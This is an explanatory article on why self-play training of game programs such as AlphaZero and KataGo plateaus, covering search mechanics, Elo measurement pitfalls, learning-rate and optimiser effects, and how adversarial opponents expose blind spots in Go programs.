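# Why self-play training plateaus and how blind spots in game-playing programs are found

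## How does a program learn a game by playing itself?

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games it plays against itself or its own earlier versions. The method needs the rules of the game and a great deal of computing, but no human games. Researchers used forms of it for checkers and backgammon decades ago, and it became famous in October 2017, when the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started from random moves and, after three days of self-play, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same procedure to chess,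 shogi (Japanese chess) and Go under the name AlphaZero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) then introduced KataGo, an open-source program that reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 50.

Self-play training sometimes stops making a program stronger, and even very strong programs misjudge positions that an amateur reads correctly. Both problems come from details of how the training works. Most of the evidence comes from Go, so readers also need to know a few of its rules.

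### A few rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 lines by 19 at full size. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain is captured and comes off the board. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, Jang compares a stone with one liberty left to a king in check, because its owner must respond at once or lose it.

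A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first. Usually the group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, and the opponent can never fill both. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even though its stones are still on the board. Human players rarely capture dead groups; they agree at the end which ones are dead. Programs train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this agreement and count every stone still on the board. The game ends when both sides pass. Each point that a player occupies or surrounds scores one, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

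In a ladder, the attacker reduces a chain to one liberty, the defender extends it to get two, and the attacker takes one away again. This repeats diagonally across the board, and the defender loses the chain at the edge. If one of the defender's stones stands in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, so the right first move can depend on a stone fifteen lines away. Beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

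### Once round the loop

An AlphaZero-style program combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value network estimates who will win on a scale from −1 to +1. These two parts of the neural network share most of their layers. All the weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

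To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit starts from the current position and follows a selection rule down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, producing move probabilities and a value. The search stores the probabilities as priors for later visits and includes the value in the running average of every move along the path. During training, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 visits per move and AlphaZero made 800.

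A game of Go has up to 361 possible moves per turn and lasts about 300 turns. The policy network narrows the search tree because the search rarely visits moves with very low prior probabilities. The search can also stop at a new position and use the value network's estimate instead of playing to the end of the game, which reduces the tree's depth.

The program then plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a game AlphaGo Zero drew it at random in proportion to the visits, for the sake of variety, and after that it always took the most visited move. The same network then searches for the other side. When the game ends, the rules give a result *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Each position of the game now carries two training targets. The policy network has to reproduce π, the share of visits that each move received, and the value network has to predict *z*. Training changes the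 weights θ so as to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *v* is the predicted result and *p* the policy network's probabilities. The first term is the squared error of the prediction, the second is smallest when *p* matches the visit shares, and the third discourages large weights.

The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per cycle and trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually, but KataGo restored a similar test. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, attributes much of the method's speed to the opponent always being exactly as good as the learner, so the problems progress from easy to hard without anyone having to sort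 them.

### The selection rule

At every position on the way down, the search follows the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated so far after move *a*, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. *P*(*a*) is the prior. *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second part and is 1.1 in KataGo.

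The second part is a bonus for moves with a good prior and few visits. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise the bonus through the square root. The search therefore depends mainly on the priors at first and on the averages later.

As an invented example, suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, which gives it a score of about 0.17. Move B has a prior of 0.05, 3 visits and an average of 0.05, but its bonus raises its score to 0.19, so B gets the next visit. Move C has a prior of 0.001 and no visits. Its bonus is 0.011, and after 1,600 visits to other moves it would still be only 0.044. KataGo gives an unvisited move a provisional value somewhat below the average of its position, so C may well get no visits, however good it is.

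Wu notes that if all moves have the same value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to their priors. The policy network then trains on its own output. It learns something new only where the search finds a difference in value that the priors did not already reflect.

### Noise at the root

To give moves like C a chance, the program adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, the position in which it is about to move:

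$$P(a) = 0.75\,p(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a)$$

Here η is a random set of probabilities that add up to one, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With the setting for Go, most of the probability falls on a few moves, which differ each turn. AlphaZero scaled this setting to the typical number of legal moves, using 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. If move C receives a tenth of the noise, its prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.026 and the search will try it. In most cases the move is bad, its average drops, and the search shifts to other moves.

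The search can also abandon a good move this way. In informal tests, Wu saw that the network's first evaluation of a good move tried because of the noise was sometimes negative, which stopped the search from looking further. KataGo therefore sets a minimum number of visits for any root move that has received at least one, equal to the square root of 2 × prior × total visits. In a search of 600 visits, move C would get at least five or six. Afterwards the program subtracts the forced visits from the training target, unless the move turned out to be good. The noise applies only at the root, so it doesn't help the search find an unlikely move three turns later.

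### Why search should beat the raw policy

The loop makes progress only if π is a better guide than *p*, as it clearly was in AlphaGo Zero. Elo ratings measure playing strength from match results, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The finished network's rating was 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give the usual definition of a policy improvement operator: a procedure that turns any policy into one whose expected result is at least as good from every position, and better from at least one, unless the policy was already optimal. Shifting probability towards moves with higher values meets this definition if the values are exact, but a value network only approximates them. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*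 (2023), AlphaZero's search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough, but nobody can check this from inside the training loop.

The search also needs enough visits. With too few, it hardly departs from the priors, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) states that AlphaZero does not guarantee improvement on a small search budget. Gumbel variants, which choose and allocate visits at the root differently, come with a proof of improvement, though it also assumes that the values are correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a proof unusual for a family of methods that mostly serve as heuristics.

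In practice, the search relies heavily on averaging the value network's evaluations across many positions. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree. This is plausible when some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges every position in the subtree in the same way, the average keeps that error.

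Training targets from search carry far more information than game results alone. Jang tried a loop that used search to pick moves but trained the policy network only on the winning side's moves, and its win rate against KataGo stalled at about 50%. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's notes on the interview, this happened because luck decides most games between evenly matched players. In 100 games of 300 moves each, perhaps one game is decided by a better move, and the training signal from that move is lost among some 30,000 neutral labels.

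### Best responses and equilibrium

Rising strength against one's own earlier versions does not by itself mean approaching perfect play. Game theory has a stricter standard. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy fixes what to play in every position, possibly at random. The best response to a strategy τ is the strategy that scores highest against τ in particular, and the exploitability of τ is the amount by which this score exceeds *v*\*, the result under perfect play by both sides:

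$$\text{exploitability}(\tau) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \tau) - v^*$$

where *u*(σ, τ) is the expected score of σ against τ. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v*\* is 0. A player who always shows rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper wins every time; one who picks each sign a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so even an opponent built only to beat it gets no more than *v*\*. An equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily win as much as possible against weak players. In Go, where both players see everything, such a strategy can choose each move based on the position alone.

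Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. In the oldest, fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In zero-sum games, these averages converge to an equilibrium. For games with perfect information, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play in general provably converges. A simple version of the argument works backwards from the end of the game. Suppose that in each round a program evaluates every position exactly, then switches to the best move in every position. After one round it plays correctly wherever a single move remains, after two rounds wherever two remain, and after as many rounds as the longest game has moves it plays perfectly everywhere.

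Real training meets almost none of these assumptions. The evaluations are estimates, and the improvement comes from a few hundred visits and small changes to the weights. The program also doesn't update every position. Go has about 10^172 positions, while AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, containing only positions that its own play reached. The idealised learner can correct one position without affecting others, whereas a network uses the same weights to evaluate every position. Fictitious play averages over the whole past, but these programs train on a moving window of recent games. Outside the ideal case, self-play can cycle among strategies if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

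Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, so it is hard to say how far the trained program is from unexploitable play. Any opponent that reliably beats the program sets a lower bound on its exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, which it does even when KataGo is set to play at a superhuman level, although it loses to human amateurs. KataGo was therefore far from unexploitable, even though it was the strongest Go program available to the public.

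### Plateaus and blind spots

A plateau is a stretch of training in which more games and updates no longer make the program stronger. A blind spot is a kind of position that a program consistently misjudges although it plays well elsewhere. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because an error that training never corrects looks like a reason for the program to stop improving.

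Plateaus and blind spots can occur separately. A program that has mastered noughts and crosses has nothing left to learn, so it is on a plateau but has no blind spot. A network too small for its game may also level off while making moderate mistakes everywhere, with no weakness that stands out. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, was still poor at ladders while its rating was climbing smoothly. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had also not reached the end of its development. They estimated that larger successors might be up to 150 Elo stronger, though the estimate rests on few rated games.

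A program can also plateau while it still has errors that training could correct. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* describes a well-trained network for Go on a 9×9 board that gained nothing from further ordinary AlphaZero training. When training games started instead from positions where the network's evaluation had differed most from the actual result, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%.

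## How can you tell that training has stopped improving?

The usual evidence for a plateau is a flat graph of Elo ratings, although the graph can also go flat while the program is still improving, or climb when it isn't. Developers therefore need to know where the ratings come from, what else they can measure, and which part of the training to change when the ratings stop rising.

### The Elo formula

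The Elo system gives each player a number *R* and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the expected score of player A against player B is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or ten wins for every loss. The formula can also be inverted, so a score of *E* in a match implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*E*/(1 − *E*)). If a new network wins 60 of 100 games against its predecessor and loses the other 40, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points.

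A 60% score over 100 games implies a lead of about 70 Elo points, but the 95% range runs from almost zero to about 145. With the same score over 10,000 games, the range would be 63 to 77. KataGo's release notes for three networks from its 2019–2020 training run give an uncertainty of about ±25 points, which is enough to hide small improvements. AlphaGo Zero's entry test required a new network to win more than 55% of 400 games, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. A network that was really 20 points stronger would pass only about one time in five.

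When a pool contains many networks, the software looks for the ratings that best fit all the results together. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, Wu, writing as lightvector, explains that KataGo's graph sets random play at zero. If new games between very old networks show that an early stage of training gained 2,000 points instead of 2,050, every later network drops by 50, even though it is no weaker than before. Large differences are also less reliable than small ones. A gap of 1,150 points means that one network wins 3:1 against networks that win 3:1 against others, and so on for six steps. This implies that the top network would beat the bottom one 750 times for each loss, but nobody has measured that directly.

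### What ratings against past versions miss

Suppose developers of a rock-paper-scissors program rate each version only against the one before. Version 1 favours rock. Version 2 favours paper and wins three quarters of the decisive games, which adds 190 points to its rating. Version 3 favours scissors and version 4 favours rock again, and each gains another 190 points. Version 4 is now rated 570 points above version 1, although the two play identically.

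A pool that includes all four versions would expose this, and KataGo's public training site mixes a variety of networks in its rating games for that reason. According to the site, its ratings may still be mildly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. Networks with a common history tend to share weaknesses, so none of them wins by exploiting those weaknesses. A single rating also can't show that the opponent Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

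The highest rating on the graph is usually a little too high, because the top one of several hundred noisy ratings tends to belong to a network that has been lucky. One forum user noticed that the rating of the network listed as KataGo's strongest had fallen from above 13,250 to 13,227 as it played more rating games. For the same reason, an older network holding the top rating is weak evidence that training has stopped improving. When the public run had produced 59.7 million games, KataGo listed an earlier network as the strongest, but by autumn 2026 the run had passed 106 million games and the newest network was on top.

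Draws make the curve flatter. If a program wins 10 games of 100 against its predecessor, draws 90 and loses none, it scores 55% and gains 35 points, the same as if it had won 55 and lost 45. The developers of the chess program Stockfish announced that version 18 had gained up to 46 points over version 17, although it won four times as many game pairs as it lost (in a pair, the two programs play the same opening from both sides). Without the drawn pairs, that 4:1 ratio would mean a gain of about 240 points. An extreme case is Animal Chess, a Chinese board game for which hzyhhzy adapted KataGo (*Recent Releases of katagomo*, 2025). More than 99% of its games end in draws, so even a program that won every decisive game could gain only three or four points.

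Forced openings can reveal differences in strength that don't show up in other test games. After a few months of extra training on 9×9 positions, KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* sometimes rated as much as 200 points above the main networks when the test games had to start from a diverse set of openings. The gap depends heavily on the test conditions, so the developers don't present it as an exact gain.

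### Flat on which axis?

The shape of a curve also depends on its horizontal axis. As a rule of thumb, lightvector expects Elo to grow with the logarithm of the amount of training, the size of the network or the time per move. Each doubling of the training data then adds about the same number of Elo points, so on a linear axis the curve starts to flatten almost immediately.

By autumn 2026, volunteers had contributed 106.3 million training games to KataGo, including about 408,000 in the latest week. If each doubling of the total added 100 points to the program's rating (an invented figure), that week's games would have added about half a point, and at that rate a gain of 25 points would take almost a year. Nobody could distinguish such slow progress from a standstill over a few months.

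Controlled experiments on smaller games support the rule, within limits. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs for Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The best rating he could reach rose by roughly 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing, then levelled off at perfect play, a plateau that doesn't need fixing. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much computing to reach perfect play.

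In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago followed a power law in network size, provided that the program had enough computing for training. Since Elo is a logarithm of strength, this means that Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of network size. Judging by their results, the best-known published programs had used networks much too small for their computing budgets.

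Their follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), complicates the advice to use a bigger network. Neumann and Gros counted how often each position occurred in the training games and found that a few were very common and most were rare. The networks reduced their errors on frequent positions first. In some games, positions from the very end were among the most frequent. Larger networks could play these games worse than smaller ones because they improved on the endings while getting worse on early positions that mattered more.

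### Other yardsticks

A program can be tested against opponents from outside its training run, which don't share its history. KataGo's developers have used Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, for this purpose. For the run that ended in June 2020, KataGo's published history gives a very rough estimate of 1,250 to 1,450 for one of Leela Zero's late networks, on a scale where KataGo's final network rated 1,919. A fixed opponent becomes less useful as the program improves. Raising the win rate from 99% to 99.5% is a gain of 120 rating points, but it changes the result of only one game in 200.

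Good results against outsiders don't rule out a blind spot either. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a Go program that uses a transformer, a type of network in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. Based on matches against KataGo, the program rated 3,877 on the scale for professional players, just short of superhuman, but it consistently lost to an opponent trained to exploit it. Opponents trained this way reveal weaknesses that ordinary matches miss, but if an attack fails, the attacker may only have needed more training.

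Exact solutions give a measure of progress that doesn't depend on opponents. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared an exact solver's answers to Go endgame puzzles with the moves of strong and weak KataGo networks, with different amounts of search and with none. Error rates measured this way remain comparable from year to year, even if the pool of opponents changes. However, exact solutions cover only a small part of Go. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu says the largest board anyone has fully solved is 5×5, or possibly 5×6, and a program's accuracy in solvable endgames is weak evidence of how well it plays openings. In Nim, a formula gives the best moves in every position, so developers can compare accuracy and rating throughout training.

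Loss curves require no extra computation, but they are easy to misread. The policy loss reaches its minimum once the network and the search give the same move probabilities, whether or not the moves are good.

The value loss has a floor that depends on the games. If the network predicts *v* and is right on average, the expected squared error in a game without draws is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z - v)^2\right] = 1 - v^2$$

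An evenly balanced position gives a loss of 1 even when the prediction is perfect, while a position with *v* = 0.8 gives 0.36. A stronger program that keeps its games close for longer can therefore show a higher loss than its weaker predecessor. Developers can partly avoid this by testing every network on the same stored positions, though the labels then come from older and weaker play.

The policy and value losses are at least worth plotting separately. Wu explains that a game provides information about moves throughout but only one result, so value prediction improves more slowly and with more noise. KataGo compensates by training the policy on fewer positions per game and playing more games with the same amount of computing.

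### Changing one thing at a time

Once several measures show that progress has stopped, the next step is to find the cause. This is difficult in self-play because a larger network also plays different games, which changes the training data. The cleanest test is to train a second network on the existing games with only one setting changed. If the second network is stronger, the original training had not extracted everything useful from those games.

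KataGo's run from December 2019 to June 2020 comes close to such an experiment, since it trained networks of three sizes on the same games. Blocks are the groups of layers stacked in a network, and all versions searched with 1,200 visits. KataGo's tables give these ratings:

| Day of the run | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.5 | 1,413 | 1,524 | 1,510 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,643 | 1,687 |
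| 129 | 1,561 | 1,651 | 1,698 |
| 136.5 | 1,547 | 1,653 | 1,680 |
| 145.5 | 1,539 | 1,648 | 1,690 |
| 150 | 1,577 | 1,759 | 1,788 |
| 157 | 1,645 | 1,908 | 1,919 |

The curve was flat from day 117 to day 145.5, and the logarithmic rule doesn't explain why. At its earlier rate per doubling of training days, the 40-block network should have gained about 65 points in those four weeks, but it gained three. During this period the developers were trying data from outside the run, with mixed results.

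KataGo's developers then cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights. For the two larger networks, they divided it by 3.5 and later by another 2. Within twelve days the 40-block network gained 229 points and the 30-block network 260, and KataGo's history attributes most of this to the cuts, not to the outside data. With large steps, random differences between batches of positions keep pushing the weights around a good setting, and smaller steps let them settle. Developers delay the cut because smaller steps also slow further learning. A network whose curve is flat at a high learning rate may therefore still gain a good deal of strength when the rate is cut, and testing this on a copy of the network takes little compute.

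The network's size mattered less than it appears to in the table. On day 117 the 40-block network was 158 points ahead of the 20-block one, but they were compared at equal visits, which gave the larger network about twice as much computing. According to KataGo's site, doubling the speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points, so with equal time the lead would have been small or nonexistent.

The smaller networks also hadn't reached their limits when the run moved on to larger ones. A 15-block network was rated 512 points when it stopped generating games. A network of the same size reached 935 after further training on later games. Longer training and better games both contributed, but the ratings don't separate their effects.

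One check is to compare the program's strength with search to the strength of its raw policy. If search still makes the program much stronger, the training targets are still better than the network, and the trouble probably lies in the network or in how it learns. If search adds little, more of the same games will teach the network little. When comparing networks from different stages of training, the search method and the number of visits have to stay fixed, because changing either can also change the program's strength. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector reports that better search alone added about 75 rating points with the same network.

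The optimiser is the procedure that uses a network's errors to adjust its weights. Muon, a recent optimiser, treats a layer's weights as a whole matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) found that, in language models, Muon matched the standard optimiser, AdamW, with about 52% of the training computation. For the board game Pente, hzyhhzy ran self-play with an older optimiser, then retrained a network with Muon and gained 50 points. A Hex network that hzyhhzy retrained on the previous year's games gained 100 points on a 15×15 board and 200 on 19×19, without new self-play.

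If retraining on the old games brings no improvement, the cause may be the games themselves. According to the release note in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo 1.8.2 fixed a problem that had probably limited the variety of the self-play games. The developers expected the fix to improve learning over the long term, particularly on small boards.

Sometimes a bug causes the plateau. In ultimate tic-tac-toe, each move determines which of nine small boards the opponent has to play on. For a while, the network in hzyhhzy's program didn't receive the previous move as an input. It still trained and played reasonably well, but the corrected, retrained version was 100 points stronger. A flat Elo curve would not have shown whether the bug or the method itself was limiting the program.

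### KataGo's public run up to 2026

In November 2020 KataGo resumed training from the end of the earlier run, this time on volunteers' computers. Much of its later progress came when the developers changed the network. They switched self-play to 60-block networks in January 2022. A year later they released a new 18-block design that was about as strong and faster to run, and in May 2024 they added a larger, 28-block version.

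In March 2026 hzyhhzy contributed another 28-block network, trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser. The announcement doesn't name the optimiser, but the network's file name contains "muon". KataGo's site describes the network as strong but doesn't say how much stronger it is than earlier ones. If it was stronger than earlier networks of the same size, then the main run hadn't learned everything it could from the public games, and the training procedure was at least part of the limit.

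Another possible explanation is the learning rate. The main run keeps its rate high so that it can continue learning, whereas someone who trains a network for release can lower it at the end. KataGo's site carried a warning about this difference in 2023, when the run's first 18-block network looked likely to be weaker than a separately released version. The 2020 figures show that lowering the learning rate alone can add over 200 points. To isolate the optimiser's effect, someone would have to train two networks that differ only in their optimiser, with identical data, equal computing and equally careful final stages.

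The effects of the next steps are even harder to separate. In April 2026 the project began using a 40-block network from hzyhhzy and the company ZhiziGo for self-play, which was larger and had been trained on additional data. On July 29 KataGo released its first official version with support for transformers, which the project described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The first transformers joined the public run in late August. By September 15 the developers suspected that training problems were keeping the transformers below their potential and were experimenting with fixes.

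The site gives no Elo figures for these steps, but in chess, *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) reports that a transformer design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the AlphaZero tradition. Together, KataGo's changes make it unlikely that the networks of early 2026 were close to the best that self-play can achieve in Go. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the optimiser, the data or the architecture.

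### The match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Shin played Black and started with two stones on the board, and White received half a point of compensation, less than usual. This gave him a lead of about 18 points of territory. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that humans cannot win an even game against AI, but that a three-stone handicap would favour him.

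Shin had five hours, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that it could consider 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds. Shin resigned the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The result surprised many experts. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) mentions analysts who had thought even six stones might be necessary. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, says FineArt, a rival program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, though those are casual games with a minute per move. If KataGo had the same chance in each game against Shin, it would lose at least two games of a three-game match less than 3% of the time. With a 75% chance, that would happen 16%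 of the time. So the match is evidence that KataGo doesn't have an overwhelming advantage at two stones, but three games are too few to show who is the favourite. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms.

The final margin is a poor measure too. In the third game KataGo recovered only seven of the roughly 18 points. Morse says this would suggest a close contest even without a handicap, which he doesn't believe. KataGo trains for handicap games by playing with more visits than its opponent, and its handicap mode favours moves that a weaker player will struggle to answer. Morse says the organisers had turned some of these features down. Shin also knowingly gave up points to keep the position simple.

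He had also studied KataGo for months. In the second game he followed a complicated opening sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake, and by then a quarter of the board was settled. Professionals have trained with programs like KataGo for a decade, so the human standard of comparison has changed since 2016.

No match against a human can show how far KataGo remains from perfect play. The result doesn't even show the full strength of the networks that existed in July, since the same network would have been stronger with more time per move. Morse expects that the sponsors may let KataGo use its handicap mode and think during Shin's turns next year, in another two-stone match. If KataGo won that match, the new settings could explain the win even if training had made no progress.

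## Why does the training loop run out of improvement?

Training stalls when the targets from searches and game results are wrong or contain nothing new. The search may only repeat the policy network's preferences, the results may come from badly played games, or nearly all games may end the same way. The network can also forget positions that no longer appear in its recent training data.

### Searches that repeat the prior

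Suppose two moves are equally good, but the policy network gives move A a prior of 0.9 and move B a prior of 0.001. The search begins with A. If the program assumes that B is worth as much as A until it has tried it, the averages in the selection rule cancel out, and so do the constant *c* and the factor √*N*. Leaving other moves aside, B gets its first visit once its bonus is larger than A's:

$$\frac{0.001}{1} > \frac{0.9}{1 + N(A)}$$

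The search first tries B after about 900 visits to A. An 800-visit search, the length AlphaZero used in training, ends before then. B therefore has no visits and a training target of 0, so training lowers its prior further. If the prior falls to 0.0001, the search doesn't try B until after about 9,000 visits.

Most programs also rate an untried move somewhat below the moves they have tried, which delays its first visit further. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a program that learned chess from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. Its search rates an untried move 0.2 below the position as a whole and uses a *c* of 1.5. With those settings, and without noise or forced visits, B would get its first visit after about 19,500 visits to A.

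Ignoring B does no harm if the two moves really are equal. But the search would take just as long to try B if it were the only winning move, because B's true value doesn't affect the search until its first visit to B.

A much longer search changes little as long as the two values look equal. After 90,000 visits, B would have about 100, or 0.1%, which is the share the policy network had already predicted. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang says this is the case in which search gives the policy network no signal.

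### When noise is not enough

Noise at the root can make the search try B earlier. If B receives a tenth of the noise and A receives none, B's prior rises to about 0.026 and A's falls to 0.675. B then gets its first visit after about 25 visits instead of 900. If the two values stay equal, B ends an 800-visit search with almost 30 visits, so its training target is between 3% and 4%. But with AlphaZero's noise setting for Go and 361 legal moves, a given move receives that much noise in only about one search out of 170.

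Whether the search recovers B also depends on the value network. Suppose the network wrongly rates the position after B at −0.40, while A averages 0.10. With KataGo's *c* of 1.1, B would get its second visit only after about 1,350 total visits. The 800-visit search therefore visits B only once, and B's target is 1/800, or 0.00125, almost exactly its old prior. KataGo's minimum-visit rule would give B about six visits, but these help only if the network judges some later positions in the line more accurately.

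The value network could correct its mistake if the program played B in a training game. However, a program that chooses moves in proportion to visits would play B once in 800 such positions, and one that always chooses the most visited move would never play it. Positions after B are therefore rare or missing in the training data, and the estimate stays wrong. Games that depend on parity, such as Nim, are especially prone to this because won and lost positions are hard for the value network to distinguish.

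*MiniZero* (2023) explains that Gumbel variants of AlphaZero add a random number to the policy network's raw score for each move at the root and search only the moves with the highest totals. They divide the visits over several rounds, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* describes how each round eliminates the weaker candidates until one is left. The training target comes from the moves' values instead of their visit counts. The value network estimates the values of moves the search hasn't visited, so those moves don't automatically get a target of zero.

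This fixes one part of the problem, but the draw still favours moves with high priors, so a move with a prior of 0.001 will often be left out. If B is drawn and the value network misjudges it, the search is likely to drop it in the first round.

### How much search is enough?

Lees and Matiisen (2026), in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, trained a Gumbel variant of AlphaZero to play Tablut, an old Nordic game on a 9×9 board. The number of search visits per move mattered more than any other setting they tried. With fewer than 128, both the search and the policy targets got worse, though they don't report by how much. More visits were impractical on their two graphics processors, so they couldn't tell whether 128 was enough.

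Braun found that raising the number of search visits from 200 to 1,600 increased a fixed chess network's score against the same opponent from 32% to 75%. At 600 visits, the search chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72% of positions. So training-length searches still miss many of the moves that the same network would find with more time.

Braun then tried varying the number of visits by position. An extra output of the network predicted how much a deeper search would change the move probabilities, and the program gave more visits to positions where the predicted change was large and fewer where it was small. For roughly the same total effort, the resulting targets were closer to those of a deep search. But the programs trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than programs trained with a fixed number of visits.

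More than a third of the positions had received only about 36% of the normal number of visits, and almost 9% had received an eighth of the normal number. In those positions the target was close to the prior, but it counted as much in training as any other. Braun suggests that the network learns little from such targets. That fits the calculation with moves A and B, although no experiment isolated it as the cause.

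The final version of the program gives every recorded move the full number of visits and raises that number during training. It also trains more often on positions where the search disagreed strongly with the priors. These positions make up 70% of the samples. The rest are drawn uniformly, because a large disagreement can also come from noise or an outdated target.

Search can even make the policy worse, most easily at the start of a run, when the value estimates are close to random. Jang therefore recommends training the value network before using much compute on search. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, 50,000 games of random moves on a 9×9 board are enough to learn a fairly good value function. On a board that small, random play produces many final positions that resemble those of real games.

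### Wrong results

The value network learns who wins when the program plays itself. Its squared error is smallest when its prediction equals the average result from a position:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z \mid s,\ \text{both sides play like the current program}\right]$$

This average can be far from the result of perfect play. Suppose Black's position is lost, but White has only one winning move and plays it in 2% of games. Black wins the other 98%, so the average result for Black is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Playing more games makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true value of −1.

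The search can correct the error if it finds White's winning move. White then plays the move more often, Black wins fewer games, and the average falls. But the search first has to explore the move despite its low prior, and the network has to evaluate the resulting position as winning for White. If the network's policy and value outputs both contain the error, each leads to training targets that reinforce it in the other.

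A wrong game result also does more damage than a wrong policy target, because it labels every position in the game. Since each game supplies only one result, the value network learns slowly, which can limit the search's ability to improve the policy, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*.

Some games end without a real result because, to save computing, programs resign positions that look hopeless. If a resigned position was actually a draw, the whole game gets the wrong label. Braun's final version disables resignation in 20% of games to measure how often resigning at a given value would have been a mistake. The program resigns only at values where, with 95% confidence, no more than 2.5% of resignations would give away a draw or a win.

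Limits on the length of games also cause trouble. An earlier version of Braun's program searched less deeply in the late part of long games and left those positions out of the main training data, so that a few very long endings wouldn't dominate it. As a result, the network had few examples of how to win a won ending, and the shallow searches couldn't make up for this. More and more games reached the length limit with no winner. The program labelled them with the value from its last shallow search, and these unreliable labels made both networks worse at endings.

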